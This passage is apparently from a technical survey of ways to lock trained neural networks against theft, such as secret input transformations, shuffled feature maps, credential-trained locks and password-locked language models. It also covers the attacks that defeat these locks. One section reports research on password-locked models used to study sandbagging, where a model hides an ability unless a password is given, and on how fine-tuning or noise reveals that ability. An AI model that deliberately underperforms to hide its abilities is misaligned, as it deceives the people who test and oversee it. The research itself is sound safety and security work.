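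The fixed module has about 10^374 possible patterns, but a random one works two times out of three. The network seems to have learned to accept almost any speckle of the right strength. An attacker who has a raw picture and its processed version can break the fixed and learned modules completely, because subtracting the first from the second gives the pattern used for all pictures. The generator does better against this attack. Wu and Chen count the remaining accuracy gap of more than five points as resistance, since researchers often treat a gain of one point as significant, but a thief who just wants a working classifier would probably be satisfied with 86% accuracy.

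The very low scores on raw pictures are also a weakness. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so a network that scores 0.63% must be identifying the pictures and then giving wrong answers. If it always labels shirts as coats, a thief only has to relabel its answers. The patent application describes an alternative loss that trains the network to spread its output evenly over the classes, which would leak less information about the correct answer.

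None of the three attacks uses the stolen weights. With a few labelled pictures, a thief could freeze the network, put an untrained generator in front of it and train the generator until the network labels the pictures correctly. The generator for Fashion-MNIST has about 430 parameters, so training it would not take much data. Wu and Chen suggest building the module into a camera so that nobody can collect pairs, but this attack doesn't need them.

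*LymphNode* also requires authorised users to add a small change to the input, and checks for it explicitly. It takes N values from the first layer's output and computes one binary digit from each, and the N digits must match a secret key. The digit for a value y is ⌊|y| · 2^s⌋ mod 2. For example, if y = 0.7 and s = 2, then |y| · 2^s = 2.8, which rounds down to 2 and gives the digit 0. An ordinary image would match the whole key by chance about once in 2^N tries. This protection is useful when the owner runs the model as a service, but someone who has the model file could probably delete the check.

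### Scrambling pictures block by block

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, scrambled the pictures instead of adding a pattern. (The first author's name appears in different forms, so this is also the MaungMaung of the 2021 paper on passports and input transformation, and the Maung Maung of the thesis.) They took the method from earlier work on defending networks against adversarial examples, and it needs no extra module and no change to the network:

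1. Cut the picture into square blocks of M × M pixels.
2. Write each block as a list of 3M² numbers, one for each pixel and colour. A 4 × 4 block gives 48 numbers.
3. Change every list in the same way, using the secret key.
4. Put the blocks back together.

The owner does this to all training pictures, and an authorised user does it to each new picture. MaungMaung and Kiya tested three ways to do step 3. A grey 2 × 2 block with the values 200, 50, 120 and 30 shows how they work.

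Pixel shuffling changes the order of the pixel values. The key (3, 1, 4, 2) sends the first value to place 3, the second to place 1, the third to place 4 and the fourth to place 2, so 200, 50, 120, 30 becomes 50, 30, 200, 120.

Negative-positive inversion uses a key of zeros and ones and replaces a value v with 255 − v wherever the key has a one. For example, the key (1, 0, 0, 1) changes the values 200, 50, 120, 30 to 55, 50, 120, 225.

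Format-preserving encryption also uses a key of zeros and ones, but it replaces the chosen values with whole numbers from 0 to 999 produced by a cipher. With the key (0, 1, 0, 1), four values might become 200, 731, 120 and 408, which are then scaled down to the usual range. The cipher needs a password, which was "password" in the experiments. MaungMaung and Kiya say that any password would work, because only the positions of the encrypted values matter.

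On CIFAR-10, the result depends heavily on the block size. The unprotected network scored 95.45%. Wrong-key figures in this table are averages over 1,000 random keys.

| Block size | Shuffling: right key / wrong key (%) | Inversion: right / wrong (%) | Encryption: right / wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 2 | 94.76 / 36.36 | 95.32 / 18.44 | 93.80 / 15.69 |
| 4 × 4 | 92.58 / 20.23 | 93.41 / 12.67 | 92.29 / 18.38 |
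| 8 × 8 | 86.40 / 17.00 | 91.54 / 71.35 | 92.00 / 47.07 |
| 16 × 16 | 77.24 / 10.57 | 92.68 / 88.27 | 91.38 / 72.91 |

Larger blocks make shuffling more protective but lower accuracy for authorized users. A 16 × 16 shuffle destroys so much of the image that accuracy is only 77% even with the correct key.

Inversion and encryption protect a model less well as blocks get larger, even though larger blocks allow far more keys. With 16 × 16 blocks, a random wrong key for inversion still gives 88% accuracy, so the key offers hardly any protection. This is probably because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere and can't learn a separate rule for each of 768 positions, so it learns features that survive inversion in general and work with any key. Training included no wrong keys, so nothing discouraged this. Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, calls the general problem key absorption: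 if an owner trains only with the right key, the network tends to become insensitive to the key.

Image size also affects how well the key protects the model. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes, shuffling pixels within 2 × 2 blocks gave 73.00% accuracy with the right key and 46.57% with a wrong one. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly the same, so shuffling such small blocks mostly mixes up the colours. Inversion with 4 × 4 blocks worked much better, giving 72.63% with the right key and 0.68% with a wrong one, compared with 73.70% for the unprotected network. This is very good protection against random wrong keys, but they are not the only threat.

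### Finding the key with 1,128 swaps

A 4 × 4 block has 48 values, so it can be shuffled in 48! (about 10^61) ways. Inversion and encryption have 2^48 (about 3 × 10^14) keys each. Trying every shuffle is infeasible, and trying 2^48 keys would take a lot of computation because each one requires running the network.

MaungMaung and Kiya's trial-and-error attack, mentioned in the first section, needs far fewer tries. The thief starts with a random key and measures the stolen network's accuracy on some labelled pictures, then swaps two positions in the key and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. The search tries each pair of positions once, so a key with 48 positions takes 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 swaps. With 1,000 labelled pictures, that is about 1.1 million predictions, which a single GPU can make in minutes.

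| Transformation, 4 × 4 blocks | Possible keys | Accuracy after search, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy after search, CIFAR-100 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffling | 10^61 | 25.66 | 10.20 |
| Inversion | 3 × 10^14 | 37.44 | 8.78 |
| Encryption | 3 × 10^14 | 80.97 | 49.18 |
| All three together | 10^90 | 11.00 | 1.47 |

Inversion and encryption have the same number of keys, but the search did more than twice as well against encryption. The number of keys is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find a good one. A nearly correct key gives nearly correct answers, so the thief can use accuracy to tell whether the search is getting closer. In a separate test, one wrong bit in an inversion key lowered accuracy by 9.68 points on average, while swapping two positions in a shuffling key lowered it by only 1.79.

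The search is also weaker than it needs to be. It swaps pairs of bits, which never changes the number of ones in the key. For inversion and encryption, a search that starts from a random key can reach the true key only if both have the same number of ones, which happens about one time in twelve. Flipping single bits would avoid this. The thief could also make several passes, restart from new keys, or watch the loss, which changes more smoothly than accuracy. AprilPyone and Kiya mentioned in 2020 that a thief might use the loss. A more careful thief would therefore probably get well above the 37% for inversion. Combining all three transformations stopped this particular search but lowered the honest user's accuracy to 90.50%.

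If the values in a block are all different, a thief who sees one picture before and after scrambling can compare the two versions to find where each value moved, without searching through possible keys.

### Retraining the scrambled network

The thief can also ignore the key and retrain. MaungMaung and Kiya gave the thief part of the CIFAR-10 training set and let the stolen network train for 30 more rounds with a forged key:

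| Labelled pictures, 4 × 4 blocks | Shuffling (%) | Inversion (%) | Encryption (%) | All three (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12.69 | 10.57 | 10.15 | 11.15 |
| 1,000 | 46.73 | 47.41 | 40.52 | 48.13 |
| 10,000 | 86.31 | 87.06 | 86.04 | 83.27 |

They conclude that the scheme is robust because the thief never reaches the accuracy that the right key gives. They did not measure how accurate a new network trained on the same pictures would be. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would probably also pass 80%, so the stolen weights may have helped the thief only a little, which would favor the owner.

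Smaller blocks seem to protect the model less well by this standard. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) repeated the attack on networks with 2 × 2 blocks and reached 75% to 81% accuracy with 1,000 images. A new network trained on so few images would probably do much worse, so the protected model was still valuable to the attacker.

Some thieves want a stolen network as a starting point for a different task. MaungMaung and Kiya took networks locked on CIFAR-100 and retrained them on all of CIFAR-10. An unprotected network retrained the same way reached 90.60% accuracy. The locked networks reached 83.46% with shuffling, 83.52% with inversion and 86.18% with encryption, 4.4 to 7.1 points lower.

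### An input key is a key to the first layer

Scrambling the input can look like a different kind of protection from scrambling the weights, but for many networks the two are the same. Suppose the first layer reads one whole block at a time and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. A shuffle is also a matrix, P, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. The network computes

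W(Px) = (WP)x

and WP is just W with its columns in a different order. A locked network that reads shuffled pictures is therefore an ordinary network with a reordered first layer.

The unit from the earlier examples, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, outputs 0.7 for a block of two pixels with values 2 and 0.5. If the key swaps the two pixels and the owner swaps the weights to match, the unit receives 0.5 and 2 and still outputs −0.5 + 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. A thief without the key inputs the pixels in their original order, so the locked unit computes −2 + 0.25 + 0.2 = −1.55, which the ReLU turns into 0.

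Inversion works in a similar way. If the software first rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1, inverting a pixel reverses its sign, and the owner can match that by reversing the sign of one column of W. Without the rescaling, the bias must change as well. No change to W and the bias can match encryption exactly, because a cipher is not a linear operation.

Iijima, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *Protection of SVM Model with Secret Key from Unauthorized Access*, also found that protection left accuracy unchanged in the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that compares a new picture with stored training pictures. Shuffling the pixels of two pictures with the same key preserves the distance between them and their inner product. On photographs of 38 people's faces, the protected machine scored 97.57% with the key, the same as an unprotected one, and about 3% on plain pictures.

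The key therefore protects only the first layer's parameters, and the file stores everything after that layer in plain form. A licensed customer who has the file and the key can compute WP once and get a network that works on plain pictures without the key. The customer can then give that network to anyone.

The method does not protect the architecture either. MaungMaung and Kiya count it as an advantage that the network's design stays unchanged, but this means that a thief who opens the locked file sees the same layers, widths and connections as in an ordinary one. If the first layer reads whole blocks, its shape also reveals the block size.

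The ResNets in these experiments don't quite fit the equation, because their first layer reads small, overlapping windows that cross block edges. The network has to learn to read scrambled pictures with filters that don't match the blocks, which probably explains much of the accuracy that honest users lose as blocks get larger. A thief can get round the mismatch by putting a layer that reads whole blocks in front of the stolen network. For 4 × 4 blocks, this layer has a 48 × 48 matrix and 48 constants, or 2,352 parameters, which the thief can train on labelled pictures while the network's 11 million parameters stay frozen. This seems a fairer test than swapping pairs, but MaungMaung and Kiya did not try it.

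### Locking a vision transformer without retraining

A vision transformer begins by cutting a picture into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and multiplying each one by the same matrix, called the patch embedding. It therefore reads whole blocks, and the equation above holds exactly. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, used this to lock a network after ordinary training:

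1. Shuffle the values in each patch, and reorder the patch embedding to match.
2. Invert some of the values, and reverse the matching signs in the patch embedding.
3. Shuffle the patches within the picture, and reorder the position vectors to match. (The network adds one of these vectors to each patch to record where it came from, and the later layers don't otherwise depend on the order of the patches.)

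On CIFAR-10, the locked network scored 99.03% with the key, the same as before locking, and 9.06% on plain images. *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (Iijima and Kiya, 2022) likewise locks a convolutional network whose first layer reads separate 4 × 4 patches. That network scored 90.46% with the key and 11.41% without it.

With these improvements, honest users lose nothing, and the owner can change the key without retraining or give each customer a differently locked copy, which few of the earlier schemes allow.

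The security is more doubtful. Kiya and colleagues calculate that there are about 2^8237 keys, but the only attack they tried was guessing 100 random keys. They started from a network pretrained on a large public collection of photographs, as most owners would. An attack like ArrowMatch, which compares disguised weights with a public model, should therefore work on a shuffled patch embedding. A thief could also skip the matching and use the public patch embedding and position vectors, because fine-tuning usually changes weights very little. In the common ViT-Base model, the patch embedding holds about 590,000 of 86 million parameters, or 0.7%.

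*Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (2023) replaces the shuffle with multiplication by a random invertible matrix, which mixes all the values in a patch. This makes matching harder, but doesn't stop a thief from pasting in the public layer. An owner who trained the network from scratch is safer, though the thief could still retrain the first layer alone on plain pictures. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) shows that retraining only this layer is practical, although it does so to fit a network to shuffled pictures as a defence against adversarial examples.

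Most of the newer work uses the same mathematics to keep images private. A cloud provider holds the locked network and receives scrambled images from a customer, but never gets the key, so it can't see the images clearly and can't easily use the network for itself. *A Privacy-Preserving Semantic-Segmentation Method Using Domain-Adaptation Technique* (2025) locks the patch embedding before fine-tuning, so the network starts with weights that fit the scrambled images. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) trains small additions to a frozen network on images all scrambled with the same key.

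Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, extended the idea to finding objects in photographs. On COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, their largest network scored 55.8 out of 100 with matching keys and 56.6 without protection. They attribute the small loss to JPEG compression. When the pictures were scrambled but the network was not locked, the score was 0.4. They didn't report the score for a locked network given plain pictures, which is the mismatch a thief would face. It should be about as low.

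A privacy scheme doesn't always control access. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (2026), every picture has its own random keys, and the network learns to handle all of them. This limits the harm from a leaked key, but anyone with the network's file can use it with a made-up key. The privacy may also be weaker than it looks. *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2023) reports that CLIP, a network that measures how similar pictures are, still rates two copies of a picture as very similar when they are scrambled with different keys. An attacker can therefore prepare with any key, then use a generative model to recover visible features from scrambled pictures.

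### Moving the key inside the network

A colour picture has only three values per pixel, so small blocks allow few keys. A feature map, the output of one convolutional layer, can have hundreds of channels at each position. AprilPyone and Kiya therefore shuffled feature maps instead of pictures, and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of five places in the network. All five models scored about 95% on CIFAR-10 with the right key, close to the unprotected model's 95.45%, and about 10% with a wrong one. Their own version of Chen and Wu's scheme scored 92.89% with the module and 14.21% without it.

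| Place of the shuffle | Possible keys | After greedy search (%) | Retrained on 100 pictures (%) | Retrained on 1,000 pictures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 256! | 20.17 | 18.47 | 69.42 |
| Layer group 1 | 256! | 16.35 | 22.37 | 78.54 |
| Layer group 2 | 512! | 23.58 | 21.75 | 74.94 |
| Layer group 3 | 1024! | 50.13 | 20.84 | 80.99 |
| Layer group 4 | 2048! | 89.30 | 87.43 | 94.63 |

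The lock with the most keys, which sits after the last layer group, is by far the weakest. Beyond that point a ResNet-18 only averages each channel and applies a small classifier with about 5,000 parameters, so a thief has little to repair and needs only 100 pictures to do it. Locks near the front hold up better against the search, but 1,000 pictures still bring all of them to about 70% accuracy or more.

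Encrypting feature maps also helps with tasks that need exact positions. In *Access Control with Encrypted Feature Maps for Object Detection Models*, Nagamori, Ito and colleagues (2022) first tried shuffling the input pictures of an object detector. With 12 × 12 blocks, the detector's score fell from 0.769 to 0.489 (out of 1) even with the right key, because shuffling pixels within a block blurs where an object begins and ends. They then shuffled only the channels at each position of a feature map, which moves nothing within the picture. A map with 256 channels has about 2^1684 possible channel orders.

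| Shuffled feature map | Score with right key | Score with wrong key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.761 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 0.770 | 0.175 |
| 9 | 0.771 | 0.568 |
| 11 | 0.751 | 0.725 |

Shuffling a late feature map barely protects this detector, because it predicts from feature maps at several depths and the predictions from earlier maps still work. Each training step took 0.217 seconds with the shuffle and 0.167 seconds without it.

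Reordering a model's weights can also replace a secret key that shuffles channels. The next convolution applies the same weights at every position, so reordering those weights by channel has the same effect as undoing the shuffle. A licensed customer can do this reordering once and then use the model without the key.

Nagamori and colleagues tested only random keys, and they assume that the thief doesn't know which feature map the owner shuffled. AprilPyone and Kiya also consider the shuffled map hard to identify, but their key search assumes the worst case, in which the thief knows which map it is. This is the fairer test by Kerckhoffs' principle. Hiding the choice of map adds little security anyway, since the detector has only 11 feature maps and a thief can try an attack on each in turn.

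Yan's SpanKey, from 2026, replaces the shuffle with a signal that changes at every use. The owner keeps a secret set of basis vectors and mixes them in random proportions to make a fresh key k each time. The network then multiplies its internal values h by a factor that depends on the key, somewhat as a passport layer does:

h′ = h(1 + γ tanh k)

γ sets the strength of the signal, and tanh keeps each factor bounded. Any mixture of the secret vectors is a valid key, but a random vector almost never is.

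When Yan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with valid keys only, it scored 90.4% with a valid key, 90.1% with a wrong one and 81.8% with none. Adding the key to the internal values instead of multiplying by it lowered the wrong-key score to 31.7%. Yan's main remedy is to also train on wrong keys, teaching the network to assign inputs with those keys to an extra "reject" class. The second term in Chen and Wu's 2018 loss served a similar purpose for raw pictures.

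Yan makes no cryptographic claims for SpanKey and says that it doesn't withstand an attacker who has the leaked weights and a small amount of labelled data. A thief who copies the model file already has the weights, so they would only need to label some pictures to get around the protection.

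## Models trained to perform only when the input carries a credential

Chen and Wu's secret pattern is one example of a wider approach, in which the owner trains the network to work properly only when the input carries a small credential, such as a faint pattern or a password. The credential leaves the input almost unchanged.

The owner trains the network on inputs with the credential, paired with the correct answer, and inputs without it, paired with a wrong answer, a refusal or the answer of a much weaker model. The training loss has one term for each kind of input, much like Chen and Wu's. Attackers plant backdoors in the same way, but they train the network to work normally until a rare trigger makes it misbehave.

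A password check in the surrounding software, such as LymphNode's, doesn't protect the model file, because a thief can delete the check or load the weights into another program. A trained lock has no separate check to delete, because the condition is part of the same weights that perform the task. The thief has to change the weights instead, so the strength of the lock depends on how much retraining that takes.

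### Invisible tokens in pictures

In M-LOCK, which Ge Ren and co-authors published in 2022, the token is a coloured patch that looks the same in every authorised picture. Someone who collects a few of these pictures can spot the patch and copy it.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveDaemon*, replaced the patch with faint noise that differs for every picture and every user. A small network, the token generator, takes a picture and a string that identifies the user, and produces the noise, which serves as the token. The string has 64 bits, plus 63 extra bits that let a matching decoder recover it even if the picture is somewhat damaged in transit. The owner trains the classifier on pictures with tokens and correct labels, mixed with plain pictures that all have the same wrong label. Only about a fifth of these pictures need tokens.

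| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 400 classes | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActiveDaemon: before locking | 93.41 | 73.79 | 76.73 | 98.67 |
| ActiveDaemon: with token | 92.36 | 72.91 | 75.39 | 96.04 |
| ActiveDaemon: without token | 11.30 | 2.33 | 1.91 | 2.89 |
| M-LOCK: before locking | 89.76 | 69.03 | 72.25 | 98.21 |
| M-LOCK: with token | 88.80 | 67.85 | 68.04 | 95.77 |
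| M-LOCK: without token | 10.54 | 2.51 | 1.20 | 2.97 |

Ren and colleagues report that the lock cuts unauthorised accuracy by up to 81% and authorised accuracy by less than 1.4%. Those figures fit the first three datasets, but on the traffic signs unauthorised accuracy fell by 93 points and authorised accuracy by 2.63 points. The lock changes only the values of the weights, so a thief who opens the file sees the architecture of an ordinary ResNet.

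A thief who added random noise to a picture, or used a token made for a different picture, did no better than guessing. A thief who used the training data to reverse-engineer a token reached up to 47.66% accuracy on ImageNet. Someone with all of that data could train a better network from scratch, so this attack matters only if it works nearly as well with a small part of the data.

A token generator trained on CIFAR-100 also unlocked the ImageNet classifier, with accuracy 2.45 points lower. Ren and colleagues present this as a convenience for the owner, who can reuse one generator. But the result is worrying, because if the classifier was not trained on that generator's tokens, a thief could perhaps train a generator on public pictures with the published code and unlock the network without any secret.

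The fine-tuning test by Ren and colleagues is weak evidence that their lock is robust. They retrained locked networks for 50 rounds on a different dataset, for instance from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs, and called the lock robust because accuracy stayed low. In eight of the nine cases, accuracy with a token was within eight points of accuracy without one, so retraining had largely erased the lock's effect. They did not test retraining on correctly labelled pictures for the original task, which is what a thief who wants the original classifier would do. When AprilPyone and Kiya retrained networks with shuffled feature maps this way, 1,000 pictures were enough for about 70% accuracy or more. A token lock would probably be no more resistant to this attack.

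*ModelLock* (2024) makes a much larger change to the picture. The owner uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit all the fine-tuning pictures according to a secret text prompt. An authorised user edits each new picture in the same way, which requires the prompt, the same diffusion model and the same editing settings. The lock works well only if the edited pictures differ greatly from the originals, so anyone who sees one can probably recognise the style easily. The user also has to run the diffusion model before every prediction.

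ModelLock uses a generative model to lock other image models. FMLock is one of the few attempts to lock generative models themselves. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of defences that act before a theft as one of the main gaps in the field.

### Passwords for language models

For a language model, the credential can be ordinary text. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a key of ten random tokens in the system prompt to unlock one subject. During training, the model learned to prefer a detailed answer on that subject when the key was present and a refusal when it was not. It answered questions on other subjects normally with or without the key.

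*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the theft of access keys to models that companies fine-tune through a provider's online service. The company puts a wake phrase, "Hey! SylphicMind!", in front of 90% of its training questions and changes the answers to the other 10% to "Sorry, I don't know." Su and colleagues tested this on six open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Lock, model and task | Score after ordinary fine-tuning | Score with credential | Without credential |
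| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SudoLM, Llama 2 7B, medical questions | 82.2 | 84.1 | refuses |
| SudoLM, Llama 3 8B, medical questions | 91.8 | 92.5 | refuses |
| Identity Lock, Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 69.64 | 68.47 | answers 0.72% |
| Identity Lock, Mistral 7B, exam questions | 52.90 | 49.68 | answers 3.66% |
| Identity Lock, GPT-4o mini, exam questions | 70.00 | 77.00 | answers 1.00% |

The locks work less well in conversation, where the locked GPT-4o mini still answered 19.45% of medical dialogue questions without the wake phrase. The public Llama 3 8B scored 81.2 on the SudoLM medical questions before any fine-tuning, so the lock protected about 11 points of private improvement. A thief could get the rest by downloading the public model.

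SudoLM's key has about 10^45 possible values with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues tried ten random keys at each of three lengths, found that all of them failed, and concluded that only an exact match works. Random keys can't show this, because almost every token in them is wrong. Keys close to the correct one are a more useful test, and some of them work. Su and colleagues locked a model with the word "Vivid" and found that "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each made it answer at least 99.8% of questions. The unrelated word "Spark" made it answer 33%. When the key was the invented name "SylphicMind", most substitutes failed, but "EtherealMind" unlocked the model completely.

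*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the same weakness in a password lock on harmful behaviour. Typing the password in capitals, in a different character set or with altered spelling produced harm scores 0.14 to 0.55 higher than the unmodified model's. A filter that normalised spelling and blocked the password did not prevent unlocking. Nearly correct keys also partly worked for scrambled pictures.

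Someone can also get past a password without guessing it. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) locked the maths ability of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model behind a password and attacked it with four methods that write adversarial prompts. Between 57% and 95% of the attempts got an answer instead of a refusal. They counted any reply without refusal words as a success, so some of those answers may have been wrong.

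### How many examples reopen a lock

A trained lock suppresses an ability but can't remove it, because the right password has to bring the ability back. Suppose the unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2 gets a third input, which is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise. A lock could give this input a weight of 10 and lower the bias to −9.8. With the token, inputs of 2 and 0.5 give

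1 − 0.5 + 10 − 9.8 = 0.7

as before. Without it the sum is −9.3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The two weights that took all the training data are still in the file, and a thief who sets the bias back to 0.2 has the original unit. A real network spreads the switch over many weights, but a thief can let training find them.

Even random changes to a model's weights can weaken a password lock. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) added small random noise to the weights of a password-locked Mistral 7B. The model's score without the password rose in all five runs, but the same noise did not improve its score with the password.

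Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, measured how much retraining it takes. They wanted to know whether safety testers could find an ability that a model hides, so they built models that hide one on purpose. With the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", the model imitated a strong model. With no password or a wrong one, it imitated a much weaker model with one or seven billion parameters. They then tried to restore the ability without the password, on four tasks:

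| Task | Locked model | Good examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | DeepSeek 7B Coder | often one |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek 7B Math | often one |
| Explaining faults in code | DeepSeek 7B Coder | often one, but below the password score |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | a few hundred |

A worked solution probably teaches the model more than a multiple-choice answer because each of its hundreds of tokens shows the model how to behave. The examples came from GPT-4 or from the datasets' own answers, and a thief could get similar ones cheaply. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the unlocked model performed better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of its own full ability.

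Retraining on one subject also unlocked others, even when each had its own password. An owner who sells maths and coding under separate passwords can't assume that unlocking one this way leaves the other locked. If the thief had no good examples but could tell right answers from wrong ones, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability. It did badly on maths, because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to learn from.

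These locks were easy to break because Greenblatt and colleagues added them to finished models and made no special effort to strengthen them. They also trained very small models (18 million parameters) that had the lock from the start. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data, but the total was still small.

### Locks hardened against fine-tuning

In 2025 Hofstätter and co-authors added a second training stage, called circuit breaking, to the password lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) gives a recipe for both stages. The first stage trains the model on 240 questions, each shown once with the password and the right answer and once without the password and with a wrong answer. The second stage changes the model's activations when the password is missing, so that they no longer resemble those of the model after the first stage alone.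 A second term in the loss preserves the model's behaviour when the password is present. The strength of the second stage needs careful tuning, because too strong a stage ruins the answers given with the password and too weak a one leaves the original lock in place.

A hardened lock does resist fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares ways of restoring a hidden ability. One of them, grafting, recovered 99% of the ability behind a plain lock but none behind a hardened one, where fine-tuning and the other methods recovered at most 19%. On the hardened model that Hofstätter and co-authors had released, grafting recovered 97% of the multiple-choice score, but the model's free-form text scored only 0.45 for coherence, against about 1.0 for a plain lock.

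The ability is still in the file, however. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's. Removing the adapter that held the second stage brought back the plain lock, which grafting opens, so an owner would have to merge the adapter into the weights before releasing the model, as the recipe above does. A thief might still estimate the merged changes by comparing the file with its public backbone. He and colleagues add that circuit breaking makes the model worse at tasks the owner did not mean to lock.

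The 19% figure is the best evidence so far for a trained lock, but it covers only particular fine-tuning runs on models with about 7 billion parameters. A fair test for an owner would lock an ability that came from private training, give the thief a larger budget, and compare the result with fine-tuning the public backbone on the same examples. SudoLM and Identity Lock lack even the simpler test, because their inventors did not try to unlock them by fine-tuning.

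### Leaked and revoked credentials

A password works for anyone who knows it, and a customer can share it in one message. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SudoLM has one fixed key and doesn't suit situations where credentials change often. Replacing the key requires retraining the model, and copies already on customers' machines still accept the old key.

The wake phrase in Identity Lock contains the model's name, which a company would normally advertise. Su and colleagues argue that even a leaked phrase helps the owner, because a thief who resells the model would have to invoke the owner's name. But the thief's server can add the phrase to each request without the buyers seeing it. Su and colleagues also expect repeated guessing to attract attention, which is reasonable for an online service but not for a stolen file that the thief can query privately.

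ActiveDaemon handles users better, at least online. The server decodes the string in each picture and looks it up in a database, so the owner can cut off one customer by changing a record. The classifier itself doesn't distinguish between customers. Ren and colleagues tried 18 random strings, and all of them unlocked it with a loss of less than two points. They also suggest using the scheme on offline devices, but there a former customer can keep using the token generator with any string. Xue and colleagues describe a similar scheme by Wu and co-authors, in which the owner builds a fixed string into each customer's generator. This helps to trace a leaked generator but doesn't disable it.

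*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) supports several keys for one language model. The method trains the model on examples with and without a key, and uses secret matrices to transform its internal values. Queries without a correct key get a dummy response. Separate keys make it easier to tell customers apart, but a customer with a valid key could probably merge that key's matrix into the weights, as with scrambled patch embeddings.

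He and colleagues concluded that it was better not to put a secret in the prompt. In their design, Locket, the provider identifies customers through their accounts and keeps one unlocked model on its own servers. For each feature a customer hasn't paid for, the server attaches an adapter that makes the model refuse to provide it. Each adapter adds less than 2% to the model's parameters and takes about a second to attach.

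In the tests, locked features scored zero, most others stayed close to their original scores, and adversarial prompts bypassed the locks at most 5% of the time. By contrast, a password lock on both maths and database queries left the maths score at 0.35, compared with 0.40 before locking. The provider can revoke access by changing the customer's account, without retraining the model. But the protection works only while customers send queries and never hold the model file. The base model contains no lock, so anyone who copied it would have every feature.

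## Obfuscating the architecture of a distributed model

The methods described so far leave a network's architecture readable. Hiding the architecture is harder than hiding the weights. A GPU can multiply by wrong weights and leave a TEE to correct the result, but it can only run operations that the software specifies. The program that runs the model has to call each operation in order, such as a convolution, then a ReLU, then another convolution, and give the sizes for each. An owner can encrypt this list of operations on disk, but the program has to decrypt it before the first operation runs.

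The remaining option is to disguise the architecture. An owner can ship a different network that produces the same outputs, or rewrite the model file together with the software that reads it, so that ordinary tools fail on both. Adding unnecessary operations to the computation can also mislead someone who tries to infer the architecture by measuring the device from outside.

### Training a shallow imitation

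Xu, Su and colleagues (2018), in *DeepObfuscation*, removed the original design altogether. They worked with image classifiers that have two parts. A feature extractor, with tens or hundreds of convolutional layers in an elaborate arrangement, turns a picture into a list of features, and a small final layer turns the features into a label. The final layer is much the same in every such network, so the valuable design is in the extractor. In GoogLeNet, for instance, each block of the extractor runs four different sequences of layers side by side. Xu and colleagues trained a plain stack of five or seven convolutional layers to imitate the extractor, and the owner ships only the stack:

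1. Replace the first block of the extractor with two to four plain convolutional layers.
2. Freeze the rest of the network and train the new layers towards two targets, the output of the original block and the correct labels.
3. Do the same for the next block, and continue until no original block remains.
4. Train the whole intermediate network further on the labels.
5. Train one shallow stack to imitate the intermediate network's entire extractor, again with both targets.

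The labels correct some of the errors that arise because a shallow network can't copy the features exactly. Step 5 is necessary because each replacement has to output as many features as the block it replaces, so the intermediate network still shows where the original blocks began and ended.

To choose the size of the filters, Xu and colleagues ignore the non-linear steps. Without them, any block would collapse into a single convolution, just as a stack of layers would collapse into one. The size of that convolution shows how much of the image each output depends on. In a ResNet block, each output depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, so the replacement needs one layer with 5 × 5 filters or two with 3 × 3 filters.

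The imitations were slightly more accurate than the originals on CIFAR-10, and much faster:

| Network | Accuracy, original / imitation (%) | Size, original / imitation (MB) | Time per picture, original / imitation (µs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 90.83 / 90.92 | 2.51 / 2.49 | 17.85 / 7.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.94 / 91.04 | 43.36 / 11.38 | 10.50 / 5.17 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.14 / 90.31 | 4.24 / 4.21 | 35.53 / 5.52 |

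This method hides the architecture better than any other in this section. The file doesn't contain the original architecture, so analysis can't recover it. The file reveals only the input size, the number of features and the number of classes. However, a thief who copies the file gets a fast classifier with full accuracy and doesn't need a key.

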